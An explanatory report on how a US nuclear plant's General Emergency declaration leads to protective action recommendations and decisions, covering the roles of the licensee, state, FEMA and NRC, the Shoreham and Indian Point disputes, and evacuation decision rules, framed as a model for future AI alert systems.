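# From nuclear emergency declaration to public protective action, and what an equivalent for AI alerts would need

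## What a General Emergency declaration sets off

A General Emergency is the highest of the four emergency classes at US nuclear power plants. The licensee, the company licensed to run the plant, declares it when the reactor's fuel is melting or about to melt and the building around it may not hold, or when attackers have taken physical control of the site. The licensee, usually a utility, then notifies state and local officials and advises them which people near the plant should leave, go indoors or take a drug against radioactive iodine. Those officials decide what to tell the public. Licensees, states and counties plan most of this years ahead and rehearse it. That makes the arrangement a useful comparison for the alert levels that developers and governments have begun to set for artificial intelligence (AI), which may or may not oblige anyone outside the AI company to act.

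In outline, the process starts when control-room instruments show that a plant condition has crossed a preset threshold, called an emergency action level. The staff on shift match the condition to one of the four emergency classes and declare it. They then call the state and the surrounding counties. If the class is General Emergency, they also pass on a protective action recommendation, which they read off a diagram prepared in advance. A governor or other responsible official makes the protective action decision, and may follow the recommendation or change it. Sirens, telephones and broadcasts then carry the instruction to the people concerned.

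At the federal level, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants and writes the rules, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews state and local emergency plans, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the radiation doses at which it advises protective action.

### The four classes

The higher the emergency class, the greater the damage to the plant and the more radiation the NRC expects it to release. The table summarizes the descriptions in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Power Plants*, which compares expected releases with the EPA's advisory doses.

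| Class | Condition of the plant | Release the NRC expects |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Safety may be degrading | None that calls for an offsite response |
| Alert | Safety has degraded substantially, or may | At most a small fraction of the EPA doses |
| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Above the EPA doses only near the site boundary |
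| General Emergency | Substantial core damage or melting has begun or is imminent, and containment may fail | Above the EPA doses beyond the immediate site |

Under the fuller definition in the NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025), a plant also enters the top class if hostile action causes the licensee to lose physical control of the facility, even if the fuel is still intact. Without such a loss of control, the definition requires only that core damage be imminent and that loss of containment (the sealed structure that should keep radioactive material in) be possible. A plant can therefore be in a General Emergency before it has released any radioactive material.

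### The zone, the actions and the doses

Planners draw an emergency planning zone about 10 miles in radius around each large reactor and prepare prompt protective actions for it in advance. *Emergency plans*, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations that contains the basic planning standards, requires the zone's boundary to follow local population, terrain, access routes and jurisdictional boundaries, so it is seldom a neat circle. A typical map in the NRC's *Emergency Planning Zones* has rings at 2, 5 and 10 miles and is divided into lettered sectors so that officials can see which towns lie under a plume. A second zone, about 50 miles in radius, covers contaminated food and water and matters little in the first hours.

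Planners have three protective actions available inside the 10-mile zone. Evacuation moves people out of the plume's path. Sheltering in place keeps them inside a closed building, which can cut their dose considerably, depending on the building. Potassium iodide (KI) fills the thyroid with stable iodine so that the gland takes up less radioactive iodine. It protects against nothing else, and planners treat it as a supplement to the other two.

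A General Emergency seldom requires evacuating the whole 10-mile zone. According to the NRC, the evacuation generally covers at least the area within 2 miles of the plant and a keyhole-shaped extension reaching 5 miles downwind and slightly to either side. Everyone else in the zone will most likely be advised to go indoors and follow emergency broadcasts.

How much radiation justifies such disruption? The EPA answers with protective action guides, each of them a projected dose at which it recommends a particular action. It measures them in rem, the traditional American unit of radiation dose, which allows for the different harm that different kinds of radiation do to the body. One rem equals 10 millisieverts, the unit in use in most other countries. The present values come from the EPA's *PAG Manual* (2017):

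- For evacuation or sheltering, the guide is a projected dose of 1 to 5 rem over four days. The EPA advises officials to begin at 1 rem and to pick whichever action, or combination, leaves most people with the lowest exposure. Sheltering may begin lower still.
- For potassium iodide, the guide is a projected dose of 5 rem to a child's thyroid from radioactive iodine.

A "projected" dose is what a person would receive over those four days without protection. It includes radiation from the plume and the ground, plus the dose from radioactive material the person breathes in. The EPA's default calculation is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes the person stays outdoors in the plume continuously for all four days. The agency's ordinary guideline for an emergency worker's total dose over an entire response is also 5 rem.

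The EPA states that these numbers are not binding and do not mark a boundary between safe and unsafe. It expects officials to weigh them against the circumstances of the accident, including the risks of an evacuation.

This describes the large reactors now in operation and may not apply to every future one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the usual standards for offsite plans already do not apply where a reactor's equivalent of the 10-mile zone stays within the site boundary. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed allowing performance-based emergency planning for all reactor types and letting each facility's design shape its zone. Under such a rule, some plants could have a General Emergency class but an emergency plan that covers few or no neighbours.

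### Why the declaration comes before the release

The first recommendation doesn't require anyone to measure or calculate a dose and compare it with the 1 rem in the dose guides, because the NRC has built that comparison into the General Emergency class. A plant in the condition that defines the class can reasonably be expected to push doses above the guides beyond the site. Officials use dose projections and field measurements afterwards, when they consider whether to extend the area.

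The licensee bases its emergency declaration on the state of the plant. *Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs the content of emergency plans, requires action levels to draw on radiation monitors and on conditions and instruments inside the plant, such as containment pressure and the response of the emergency core cooling system.

The main reason for doing it this way is time. Evacuation is slow, and the EPA notes that early in an accident, responders may have little or no data on what has escaped. But conditions at a nuclear plant generally deteriorate for hours to days before a release, which gives responders warning. An official who waited for a survey team to find the plume would use up that warning and might then evacuate people into the plume.

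A General Emergency declaration can prove to be a kind of false alarm. Operators may restore cooling, or the containment may hold, after several thousand people have left home for a release that never comes. The NRC has accepted that risk fairly openly. Under Appendix E, a licensee may not treat the time allowed for classification as a grace period in which to repair the plant and avoid declaring. It may still take measures it thinks necessary to protect the public, as long as any delay in declaring does not deny state and local authorities the chance to act.

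### The clocks

Four of the five steps below have a specified time. The first four rows follow Appendix E as of late August 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| The licensee assesses the condition, classifies it and declares | 15 minutes | The moment operators have indications that the plant has crossed an action level |
| The licensee notifies state and local agencies | 15 minutes | The declaration |
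| State or local officials decide whether to alert the public | "Promptly", with no figure | The licensee's notification |
| The warning system alerts the 10-mile zone and instructions begin to go out | About 15 minutes | In the most urgent case, the licensee's notification |
| The licensee notifies the NRC | Immediately after the state and local agencies, and within one hour | The declaration |

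The last row comes from a separate reactor rule, section 50.72 of the same title. The Code of Federal Regulations sets the same order and one-hour limit for enrichment plants. Under this order, the people who may have to organize an evacuation hear before the federal regulator does.

The first two requirements oblige the licensee to be capable of acting within 15 minutes, and the first also obliges it to declare the emergency as soon as it has identified the class. The public-alerting figure is a design objective for the warning system, and the backup system does not have to meet it. Appendix E treats immediate alerting as one end of a range and describes events that give officials substantial time to decide whether to alert the public as more likely.

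In the urgent case, the steps together allow about 45 minutes from the first indication in the control room to the public alert, if everyone uses the full allowance. The NRC traces the 15-minute notification limit to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which assumed that a release could begin as little as 30 minutes after an accident started. In an accident that fast, the release would begin before the public was alerted if each party took all the time allowed.

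The NRC now doubts that accidents go that fast. In its later computer studies of severe accidents, which began with the Peach Bottom and Surry plants, every modelled accident unfolded more slowly and had smaller releases than the older work suggested, even when operators failed to stop it. One commenter objected to the studies' assumptions about design failures and accident probabilities. The NRC maintains that the assumptions are reasonable but acknowledges that the studies left out accidents in spent fuel pools. In 2025 it wrote that these studies and newer reactor designs would probably no longer support the 30-minute assumption, and said it would consider the timing in a future rulemaking. The 15-minute figures remain in force for now.

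### A recommendation, which somebody else may refuse

A General Emergency declaration triggers a recommendation, not an automatic evacuation. The licensee has no power to give orders to anyone outside its site. The decision belongs to the "offsite decision-maker", the NRC's term for officials such as a governor or an incident commander.

It makes sense to separate the licensee's recommendation from the officials' decision. The licensee knows the reactor but may not know that a storm has closed the main road south, or that the county's buses are being used for another disaster. The NRC expects officials to combine the recommendation with their own assessment of local factors such as weather, competing events and evacuation times, and to take responsibility for the result.

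Even the first link is only partly a legal requirement. The 15-minute requirement covers notification that an emergency exists. The NRC explains that its guidance, rather than regulation, calls for including a recommendation with the notice of a General Emergency. Licensees typically choose the recommendation within the same 15 minutes, and they prepare and drill for this even though no regulation requires it.

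The official has a real choice, but it is whether to depart from a plan that the state helped to write. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, state and local plans must call for reliance on the licensee's information in setting the minimum first response. The licensee must also discuss its initial action levels with state and local authorities, reach agreement with them, obtain the NRC's approval, and then review the levels with those authorities every year. By the time a plant declares a General Emergency, the governor's staff have already accepted what the term means and roughly what advice will follow.

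How much room that leaves in practice depends on the time available. In the most urgent case, officials must decide on protective actions and alert the public within the same 15 minutes. One commenter to the NRC described the goal as giving officials 15 minutes to decide on protective actions, and suggested changing it if more time would lead to better decisions. The NRC agreed in part.

### What experience there is to judge it by

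The scheme dates from 1980, when the NRC (1980) extended emergency planning to zones around the plants and made licensing depend on FEMA's findings on state and local plans. It was a response to the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operator declared a general emergency under the older, much less extensive arrangements. No US power reactor operator appears to have declared one since.

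No American governor has received a General Emergency recommendation under the present rules, so there is no direct evidence of what a governor would order, how long it would take or who would obey. Every plant must hold an exercise with the offsite authorities at least once every two years, which the NRC inspects and FEMA evaluates. These exercises can show whether the calls go through and whether officials reach a defensible decision in time, but not how residents would respond, because residents stay at home. Computer models can compare the doses people would receive if they left, sheltered or did nothing, given assumptions about how quickly they move. To study how real crowds behave, researchers have to look at evacuations from other hazards, such as hurricanes, fires and chemical releases, or at the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which was handled by a different government.

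## Who plans, recommends, orders and checks

Six kinds of organization prepare for and respond to a General Emergency, and their legal powers explain how they divide the work better than their expertise does. The federal government licenses reactors. States have the power to close roads or order people out of their homes, and they pass some of it on to counties. The NRC can therefore require a company to plan for an accident at its plant, but it cannot require the neighboring county to plan for one.

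| Body | Duty | Legal basis | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee | Plans for and staffs the site; declares the emergency, notifies and recommends; estimates how long evacuation would take | Its NRC licence and the NRC's emergency planning rules | Order anyone outside its site to do anything |
| State | Writes the state plan, collects the local ones and submits them to FEMA; usually makes the protective action decision | Its own emergency laws | Refuse or revoke a plant's licence on grounds of radiation safety |
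| County | Runs much of the response, such as traffic control, buses and reception centres; in some states makes the decision | Powers that state law gives it | Apply to FEMA for approval without the state |
| FEMA | Reviews offsite plans, evaluates exercises and reports its findings to the NRC | A presidential order of December 1979, later executive orders and its own rules | License, fine or shut down a plant, or pass judgment on the licensee's own plan |
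| NRC | Licenses and inspects the plant, and judges emergency preparedness as a whole | The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Make a state or county plan, or take over its decision |
| EPA | Publishes the protective action guides and helps FEMA review plans | Its authority to issue federal radiation guidance | Bind any official to its doses |

Who makes the decision varies by state, and a plant near a border may need several governments to act together within minutes. *Public Meeting to Discuss Nuclear Power Plant Exercise* (EIN Presswire, 2026), a reposted official notice, lists two states and three counties as participants in the 2026 exercise at the Cooper plant in Nebraska.

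The NRC led federal work on offsite planning until December 1979, when President Carter gave the lead to FEMA after the accident at Three Mile Island. FEMA's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review and Approval of State and Local Radiological Emergency Plans and Preparedness* (1983), attribute the choice to FEMA's existing job of coordinating civil emergency planning with states and localities. The NRC kept authority over reactor licensing, so FEMA judges whether a county has enough buses but has no power over the reactor.

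### The 16 planning standards

The NRC's emergency planning rule, section 50.47(b) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, contains 16 standards for the plans on and off the site. In shortened form they are:

| No. | Subject | What the plans must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Responsibilities | Assigned duties, and staff to keep up the response around the clock |
| 2 | Plant staffing | Enough people on shift at all times, and more on call |
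| 3 | Outside help | Arrangements to request assistance and use it |
| 4 | Classification | A standard set of emergency classes and action levels |
| 5 | Notification | Procedures, prepared messages and a means of alerting the 10-mile zone |
| 6 | Communications | Prompt links between organizations, to emergency workers and to the public |
| 7 | Public information | Regular advice to residents on how they will hear and what to do first |
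| 8 | Facilities | Adequate emergency centres and equipment |
| 9 | Assessment | Methods and instruments for tracking consequences offsite |
| 10 | Protective actions | A range of actions, and guidelines for choosing among them |
| 11 | Emergency workers | Control of their radiation exposure |
| 12 | Medical services | Care for people who are both injured and contaminated |
| 13 | Recovery | General plans for re-entering the area |
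| 14 | Exercises | Regular exercises and drills, and correction of what they reveal |
| 15 | Training | Instruction for everyone who may have to respond |
| 16 | Upkeep | Named responsibility for revising and distributing the plans |

The standards mostly require that adequate arrangements exist and that somebody is responsible for them. They do not set a number of buses or a time limit for evacuating a county. Standard 10 requires guidelines for choosing protective actions, which in practice include the decision table that the licensee and the state agree on in advance.

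FEMA's counterpart is Part 350 of title 44, which repeats the 16 standards almost word for word. It marks standard 2 as applying only to licensees, and its standard 10 omits the NRC's references to potassium iodide and evacuation time estimates. This probably matters little, because Part 350 also requires FEMA to apply the NRC's section.

The detail comes from a joint handbook, NRC and FEMA's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (1980), which breaks each standard into points that a reviewer can check. It also sets out the reasoning behind the 10-mile zone, on which many of the standards depend. That reasoning came from a joint task force of the NRC and the EPA, which in 1978 declined to choose one accident and plan for that. A planner who picked the mildest case would need no plan, and one who picked the worst would be preparing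 for something extremely unlikely. The task force took a range of accidents instead and settled on a distance with these properties:

- Doses from the accidents that engineers traditionally design a plant to withstand would stay below the protective action guides outside the zone.
- So would doses from most accidents in which the core melts.
- In the worst core melts, doses that threaten life immediately would generally not occur outside the zone.
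- Detailed planning within 10 miles would give responders a base from which to extend their efforts if they had to.

The handbook states that the worst accidents would require protective action beyond the 10-mile line. The task force assumed that governments well prepared for 10 miles could improvise at 15. This is plausible for communications and command, but less so for roads and shelters that nobody has surveyed.

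### How a state's plan affects a reactor's licence

FEMA's formal review starts with a letter from the governor or an official the governor names. Part 350 allows only a state to apply, so a county cannot submit its plan alone, and the state's application must include the plans of the local governments concerned. The state must also declare that, in its opinion, the plans are adequate and that state and local governments "can and intend to" protect people offsite. A county that thinks its plan is unworkable can make it very hard for the state to sign.

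FEMA's regional office then reviews the plans with a committee drawn from other federal agencies, including the EPA and the NRC. Committee members may advise the state but may not write its plan. The regional office can send the plan to headquarters only after the state, the local governments and the licensee have carried out a full joint exercise, and residents have had a chance to question officials and suggest changes at a public meeting near the plant. Headquarters approves or rejects the plan for each plant separately.

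FEMA sends the result to the NRC under a memorandum of understanding, the agreement in which the two agencies divide their duties. The current text found on the NRC's site is FEMA and NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Department of Homeland Security/Federal Emergency Management Agency*. When FEMA reviews only the plans, before any exercise, it can reach one of three verdicts:

- The plans are adequate, and there is reasonable assurance that governments can carry them out with few or no corrections.
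- The plans are adequate, but governments must correct something or demonstrate supporting measures before FEMA can say whether they would work.
- The plans are inadequate, and governments cannot carry them out until they revise them.

The NRC combines this with its own review of the licensee's plan. Before issuing a first operating licence, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. In a licensing case, FEMA's finding about the offsite plans is a rebuttable presumption, so the NRC's judges accept it unless another party produces evidence to overturn it. FEMA can also give the NRC an interim finding on existing plans, without waiting for a state to complete the formal process.

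To approve a state's plan, FEMA must find that appropriate measures *can* be taken, while the NRC must find that they can and *will* be taken. The difference matters little in most places, because a state that has written and practised a plan presumably means to use it. It becomes the main point of dispute when a government refuses to plan.

Neither test involves a probability. In FEMA's *Publication of Radiological Emergency Preparedness (REP) Program Strategic Review Draft Final Recommendations* (1998), a joint committee of FEMA and NRC staff defined reasonable assurance as assurance that the health and safety of people near a plant can be protected if an incident occurs there, which is close to circular. The committee also reported that state and local officials and others in the programme disliked FEMA's reliance on one exercise every two years to confirm reasonable assurance, and said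 its regional offices applied the programme inconsistently. The committee proposed using more kinds of evidence, including responses to real emergencies.

### Losing approval

A plan can lose its approval after the plant has opened. If FEMA decides that a plan no longer gives reasonable assurance, it tells the governor and the NRC why. The state then has four months to fix the problems or submit an acceptable plan for fixing them. If it does neither, FEMA withdraws approval and announces the withdrawal in the largest local newspaper.

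FEMA's decision does not close the reactor. The NRC reviews it and reaches its own conclusion on overall preparedness. If the NRC also finds no reasonable assurance, it notifies the licensee and starts what both agencies call the 120-day clock. If the problem remains after 120 days, the commissioners decide whether to shut the plant down or take other enforcement action. If each agency used its full period in turn, about eight months would pass between FEMA's first warning and that decision. The NRC may act sooner under its other powers.

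The state or county may cause the deficiency, but the NRC can penalize only the licensee, which has no authority over either government. The licensee has every reason to offer money, equipment and staff, but it cannot consent on a sheriff's behalf.

The memorandum also covers disasters such as hurricanes and floods, which can block an evacuation route even if they leave the plant undamaged. If a disaster badly damages the area around a plant and FEMA doubts that the offsite plan would still work, it informs the NRC and may review the damage. The NRC has to give FEMA its schedule for restarting the reactor and takes FEMA's conclusions into account.

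The NRC makes the reasonable assurance finding for an initial licence, and under section 50.47 a renewed licence needs no new finding. Opponents who think the roads around a plant have become too crowded therefore can't use its licence renewal to reopen the finding. They have to persuade FEMA or the NRC that current preparedness has failed.

### Who pays

The licensees pay for FEMA's work through fees meant to recover at least 100 percent of what FEMA expects to spend on the programme (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Each site pays one amount based on the average cost of evaluating its exercises, and a second amount, the same for every site, that covers everything else, from plan reviews to training. The money goes into a dedicated Treasury fund. The fee rule was still in the code in mid-2026.

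*Fee for Services in Support, Review and Approval of State and Local* (1991), an older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, justifies charging the licensee for a review requested by a state on the grounds that the licensee is the "ultimate beneficiary" of the service. In 1991 FEMA charged $39 per hour of professional staff time.

The licensee pays for the review of the emergency plans on which its licence depends. This could create a conflict of interest, but the risk is smaller because the licensee cannot choose its reviewer and owes the fee whatever the verdict. The fee does not cover state and county spending on planners, radios and training, which many states recover from the utilities through separate charges or agreements. That money can give a county a reason to stay in the programme.

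### FEMA's position in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump created a council to review FEMA and spoke of possibly getting rid of the agency, but its formal role around nuclear plants continued. FEMA's current agreement with the NRC dates from June 2025, less than a year after the version it replaced, according to the NRC's *Memoranda of Understanding* (2025). Under the agreement, FEMA remains the lead federal agency for offsite plans. In May 2026 FEMA's Kansas City office was due to evaluate the states and counties in the Cooper exercise while the NRC evaluated the plant, according to a notice on EIN Presswire.

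Fees from licensees give the programme some protection against cuts to FEMA's general budget, but not against a loss of experienced evaluators or a reorganization that moved the work elsewhere. Under the 1993 agreement between the agencies, which the code still reproduces, the NRC might review the offsite plans itself if an emergency or other unforeseen problem kept FEMA from delivering a finding in reasonable time. The lists of duties in the 2025 memorandum contain no such provision. The NRC still has the legal authority to judge preparedness, but it would need people who know how to assess a county's traffic plan.

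FEMA's workload may also shrink. If new reactors qualify for planning zones that end at their own fences, FEMA will have no offsite plans to review there. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hopes to have the final version of the July 2026 reactor licensing proposal before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

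### Shoreham, where the governments refused

The description so far assumes that states and counties want to take part, but participation is voluntary. Most want to, because they have residents to protect whether or not they like the plant, and because the planning brings money and equipment. On Long Island in the 1980s, both the county and the state refused.

By February 1983, the Long Island Lighting Company had nearly finished building a reactor at Shoreham, on Long Island's north shore in Suffolk County. The island is narrow, its roads are crowded, and residents east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to reach the mainland by road. That month, the county legislature concluded that no plan could protect residents in a serious accident, and resolved not to adopt one. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county and declined to impose a state plan.

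The company then wrote its own offsite plan. Its employees would have directed traffic, driven buses and helped to run the response as the Local Emergency Response Organization. In 1985 a New York court ruled that the company had no legal authority to perform such functions. Federal guidance later added a supplement for utilities in this position to the joint handbook. The supplement, *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (Podolak, Sanders and colleagues), lists functions that may need a government's permission, including directing traffic, blocking roads, putting up traffic signs and towing vehicles off public roads.

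FEMA evaluated an exercise of the company's plan in February 1986, without the participation of the county or the state. Its regional director, Frank Petrone, wanted the report to say that there could be no reasonable assurance without those governments, and he resigned that spring after a dispute with headquarters over the statement. Standard 1 supported him, because it requires state and local organizations to have assigned responsibilities, and at Shoreham they had refused them.

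### The 1987 rule

In November 1987 the NRC changed its licensing rule to deal with such refusals. Congress had already opened the way, since laws on the NRC's funding and powers had allowed it to license a plant on the strength of a state, local *or utility* plan. Under the amended section 50.47, an applicant that cannot meet the standards because governments will not take part may still receive a licence if it shows that:

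- the governments' refusal is wholly or substantially the reason it cannot comply;
- it has made a sustained, good-faith effort to win their participation, and has given them copies of its plan;
- its own plan gives reasonable assurance that running the plant does not endanger public health and safety.

The NRC judges the company's plan by the same 16 standards, allowing for what only a government could have supplied. To fill the remaining gap, it assumes that state and local officials would do their best to protect the public in a real emergency. It may also presume that they would generally follow the company's plan. Lawyers called this the "realism" rule.

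A government may rebut the presumption that it would follow the company's plan. The rule's example is a government that offers, in good faith and in good time, an adequate plan of its own that it would actually use. This was of little help to Suffolk County, which had refused because it believed that no adequate plan was possible. The rule's wording allows other kinds of evidence but does not specify any.

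The supplement by Podolak and colleagues went further than the rule by telling reviewers to assume that the absent officials *would* follow the utility's plan and would have enough resources to carry out their parts of it. It did not assume that the officials would know the plan as well as if they had helped write it, so the utility had to provide liaison staff to advise them during the emergency. The utility also had to have the physical means to sound the public alert, even if someone else was responsible for sounding it.

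A footnote shows how far the assumption could reach. If an exercise calls for more cars to be towed off the roads than the utility can manage, reviewers could apply the realism concept and assume that the missing governments would willingly tow the rest.

### Is the presumption sound?

The common-sense case for it is that even a governor who has spent years fighting a nuclear plant would act if its core were melting. Officials have legal duties to protect the public, and no politician would want to defend having refused to order an evacuation as a matter of policy. Emergency services also respond to chemical spills and fires for which they have no site-specific plan. On this view, it is unrealistic to assess a plant as if the police would not respond.

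The issue is also constitutional, because the Atomic Energy Act leaves radiation safety at reactors to the federal government. If a county could stop a completed plant by declining to attend meetings, it would have a veto that Congress had not given it, and could use it for reasons unrelated to emergency planning. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1988 when Massachusetts challenged it.

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still reject the conclusion on the grounds that a willing official may be unprepared. In the fastest accidents, the public alert should follow the licensee's call by about 15 minutes, and an official who has never opened the company's plan would spend those minutes learning what it contains from a utility employee. Exercises cannot close this gap, because the NRC does not require a refusing government to take part in them and so cannot test the response it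 presumes.

Officials may also refuse because they doubt the roads could handle an evacuation, whereas the presumption treats refusal as a political gesture. An official who has concluded that Long Island cannot be evacuated might sensibly make a best effort by telling people to stay indoors, even if the company's plan recommends otherwise.

The NRC accepted that a utility plan would probably protect the public less well than one with state or local participation, but maintained that the lesser protection could still be adequate. That is a defensible position on where to set a minimum. The presumption that officials would do their best also seems safe. Concluding that they would follow the utility's plan and have what it requires takes evidence about the particular county, but the supplement allowed reviewers to assume both.

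### The 1988 order and the end of Shoreham

President Reagan added a federal backstop in November 1988 with Executive Order 12657. It applies when governments "decline or fail" to plan. The phrase covers refusal as well as serious shortcomings that a government shows no commitment or ability to fix in time. FEMA's procedures for carrying out the order are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1989).

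The licensee's chief executive starts the process with a letter describing the company's attempts to secure cooperation. FEMA consults the NRC and the governments concerned and normally decides within 45 days whether the case qualifies. If it does, federal agencies can help the company plan. They can also commit their own people and equipment, but only as a last resort, after the company has used its own as fully as feasible. FEMA then seeks repayment from the licensee and, as far as the law permits, from the governments that refused to cooperate.

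If necessary, FEMA may also take initial command of the offsite response. Under the rule, command includes making and issuing protective action decisions, so this is an exception to the principle that state or local officials make those decisions. FEMA must hand control back as soon as feasible. It must also plan on the assumption that state and local authorities would commit their full resources in a real emergency and generally follow the company's plan. The order therefore supports the 1987 presumption without replacing it.

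The NRC gave Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989, but in February the company had already agreed with Governor Cuomo to give up the plant in return for rate increases and other financial relief. The plant had cost more than $5 billion, and the company sold the reactor to a state authority for one dollar. Shoreham never operated commercially and ran only at low power, for tests. The NRC's rules allow such testing without any finding on offsite plans.

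The refusal did not block the federal licence, but the plant closed anyway. The fight over the plan had delayed the plant for years while interest mounted on a reactor that earned nothing, and the state had power over the company's electricity rates. The rule had a more lasting effect at Seabrook in New Hampshire, whose zone reaches into Massachusetts. Massachusetts had refused to plan for its towns there, so the utility wrote a plan for them, and the NRC licensed the plant in 1990. Massachusetts later joined the planning. No accident at Seabrook has shown what Massachusetts officials would have done under the utility's plan.

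### Indian Point, where the counties would not vouch for their plans

At Indian Point, about 35 miles north of midtown Manhattan, the state and county governments had plans and took part in exercises but lost confidence in them. After the attacks of September 2001, Governor George Pataki commissioned a review from James Lee Witt, a former director of FEMA. Witt's 2003 report concluded that the plans and capabilities would not adequately protect people from an unacceptable dose of radiation, especially if a release was faster or larger than planners had assumed. He thought the plans had been shaped by the need to satisfy regulations rather than by a strategy for protecting people from exposure. He also faulted them for giving too little weight to terrorism and to shadow evacuation, in which people who have not been told to evacuate leave anyway and fill the roads that others need. The four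 surrounding counties declined to send the annual letters certifying their preparedness, and the state would not certify it either. FEMA at first withheld its assurance that the plans were adequate but gave it in July 2003, and the NRC let the reactors keep running. The last two closed in 2020 and 2021 under a settlement between their owner, the state and an environmental group. Witt's criticism applies beyond Indian Point, because a plan can satisfy all 16 standards and still rest on a poor estimate of how fast the accident will develop or how many people will leave.

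## Making the recommendation within 15 minutes

A crew that has declared a General Emergency normally chooses its recommendation within the 15 minutes allowed for notifying officials. The operators answer a few questions about the accident and read off the recommendation that matches their answers. They will be trying to save the reactor at the same time, possibly with only a handful of people on a night shift, so they have no time to study evacuation routes or argue about them with the governor's office.

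The questions come from Supplement 3 to the joint handbook, which the NRC and FEMA published in November 2011. The NRC (2011) put it into effect that December, along with criteria for calculating evacuation times. Licensees had previously worked from a 1996 draft, which in practice led them to treat every General Emergency as a severe accident. The 2011 version gives separate advice for the rare accident with a very early release. Its core is a one-page decision diagram with eleven notes. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, turned the diagram into a worksheet for licensees in its *Guideline for Developing a Licensee Protective Action Recommendation Procedure* (2012), usually known as NEI 12-10.

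### The default

For most General Emergencies, the diagram leads to this advice:

1. Everyone within 2 miles of the plant evacuates, whatever the wind direction.
2. People 2 to 5 miles away in the downwind sectors shelter in place.
3. Everyone else in the 10-mile zone monitors the situation and prepares to act.
4. Once the people within 2 miles have had time to leave, those 2 to 5 miles downwind evacuate too, provided the plant still meets the conditions for a General Emergency.

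This staged evacuation clears the same keyhole-shaped area as an ordinary evacuation, but in two steps, so that the people closest to the reactor can leave first, without traffic from the rest of the area. It also gives officials a simpler first decision and more time to organize traffic control for the larger area.

People who shelter stay in the building they are in, or enter one nearby. They close the windows, turn off the heating or air conditioning if the season allows, and wait for instructions. Someone at work or in a shop should stay there rather than drive home.

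Under "monitor and prepare", officials ask people to follow the broadcasts, get ready and keep off the roads. They do this because the NRC and FEMA think that people who receive no instructions are more likely to join a shadow evacuation and crowd the roads. Telling all of these people to shelter would usually be too restrictive, because parents could not collect their children.

### Downwind sectors and evacuation times

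To define "downwind", planners divide the compass into 22.5-degree sectors. The crew selects the sector the wind is blowing into and the sectors on either side, generally three or four in total. Three sectors cover a little under a fifth of the circle. The area that officials clear is often larger, because emergency plans divide the 10-mile zone into local planning areas whose edges follow town limits or natural features, and the recommendation includes every planning area that the downwind sectors affect.

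At some sites the wind commonly changes direction before the downwind area can be evacuated, so the licensee and officials may agree to include extra sectors from the start. The NRC and FEMA worry that repeated changes of instruction would make officials less credible and prompt more people to leave without being told to. The Nuclear Energy Institute rules out solving the problem by calling the whole 5-mile circle "downwind".

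An evacuation time estimate is the calculated time needed to move people out of an area. Licensees base their recommendations on the time for 90 percent of the general public, although the plans cover everyone. The last 10 percent or so, called the evacuation tail, take disproportionately longer, for example because they have a farm or business to secure. If officials waited for them before moving the next group, far more people would spend extra time near the plant. According to the NRC and FEMA, basing decisions on the 90 percent figure reduces the public's total exposure.

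Licensees may need separate estimates for day and night. The estimates leave out special events that draw crowds into the zone, so state and local officials have to account for those.

Supplement 3 is only guidance, but since 2011 Appendix E has legally required licensees to use NRC-approved evacuation time estimates when they formulate recommendations. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would limit this requirement to "predetermined, prompt" actions. Licensees would also no longer have to track the zone's population between the ten-yearly censuses and update the estimate after enough growth. The NRC argues that few licensees have ever met the criteria for such an update, and that each ten-yearly study already calculates how evacuation times would change as the population grows. This argument is reasonable for most sites,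 but less so for a site whose estimate is close to a limit that changes the recommendation.

### Is the accident progressing rapidly?

The crew first decides whether it has a rapidly progressing severe accident. This is a General Emergency in which the plant can no longer cool the core and the containment has quickly failed or been bypassed. A significant release could follow in about an hour.

The crew answers yes only if it can confirm this immediately, and no if it is unsure. Defaulting to no seems less cautious, and NRC staff explained the choice in their comments on NEI 12-10. They had decided that the crew should assume no rapid accident was happening unless one was evident, partly because a control-room procedure has to be simple enough to complete within 15 minutes.

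The same comments show how narrow the category is meant to be. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked whether a plant could use its severe accident management guidelines, the instructions operators turn to after core damage, as the threshold. NRC staff replied that operators might not be using those guidelines in the first hour. The staff preferred a test based on actual containment failure, as far as the control room can detect it, over one based on a threat to containment. A General Emergency can be justified if the water in the reactor has dropped to the top of the fuel, or if the plant has been without alternating current for longer than its design allows, but in either case the accident is not rapid in this sense while the containment is intact.

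If the answer is yes, the recommendation depends on how long people would take to leave:

| Area | Recommendation in a rapid accident |
|---|---|
| Within 2 miles | Evacuate if 90 percent can leave in 2 hours or less; otherwise shelter |
| 2 to 5 miles downwind | Evacuate if 90 percent can leave in 3 hours or less; otherwise shelter |
| 5 to 10 miles downwind | Shelter |
| Rest of the zone | Monitor and prepare |

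The limits come from modelling in the NRC's *Review of NUREG-0654, Supplement 3*, and a licensee may replace them with limits from an analysis of its own site. People who shelter leave later, in stages, once leaving is safer.

Supplement 3 is not quite consistent about the outermost area. In its main text, evacuation is the best action at any site where 90 percent of the people in the whole 10-mile zone could leave in less than about 3 hours. The notes to its diagram, which NEI 12-10 follows, call for people 5 to 10 miles downwind to shelter in every case.

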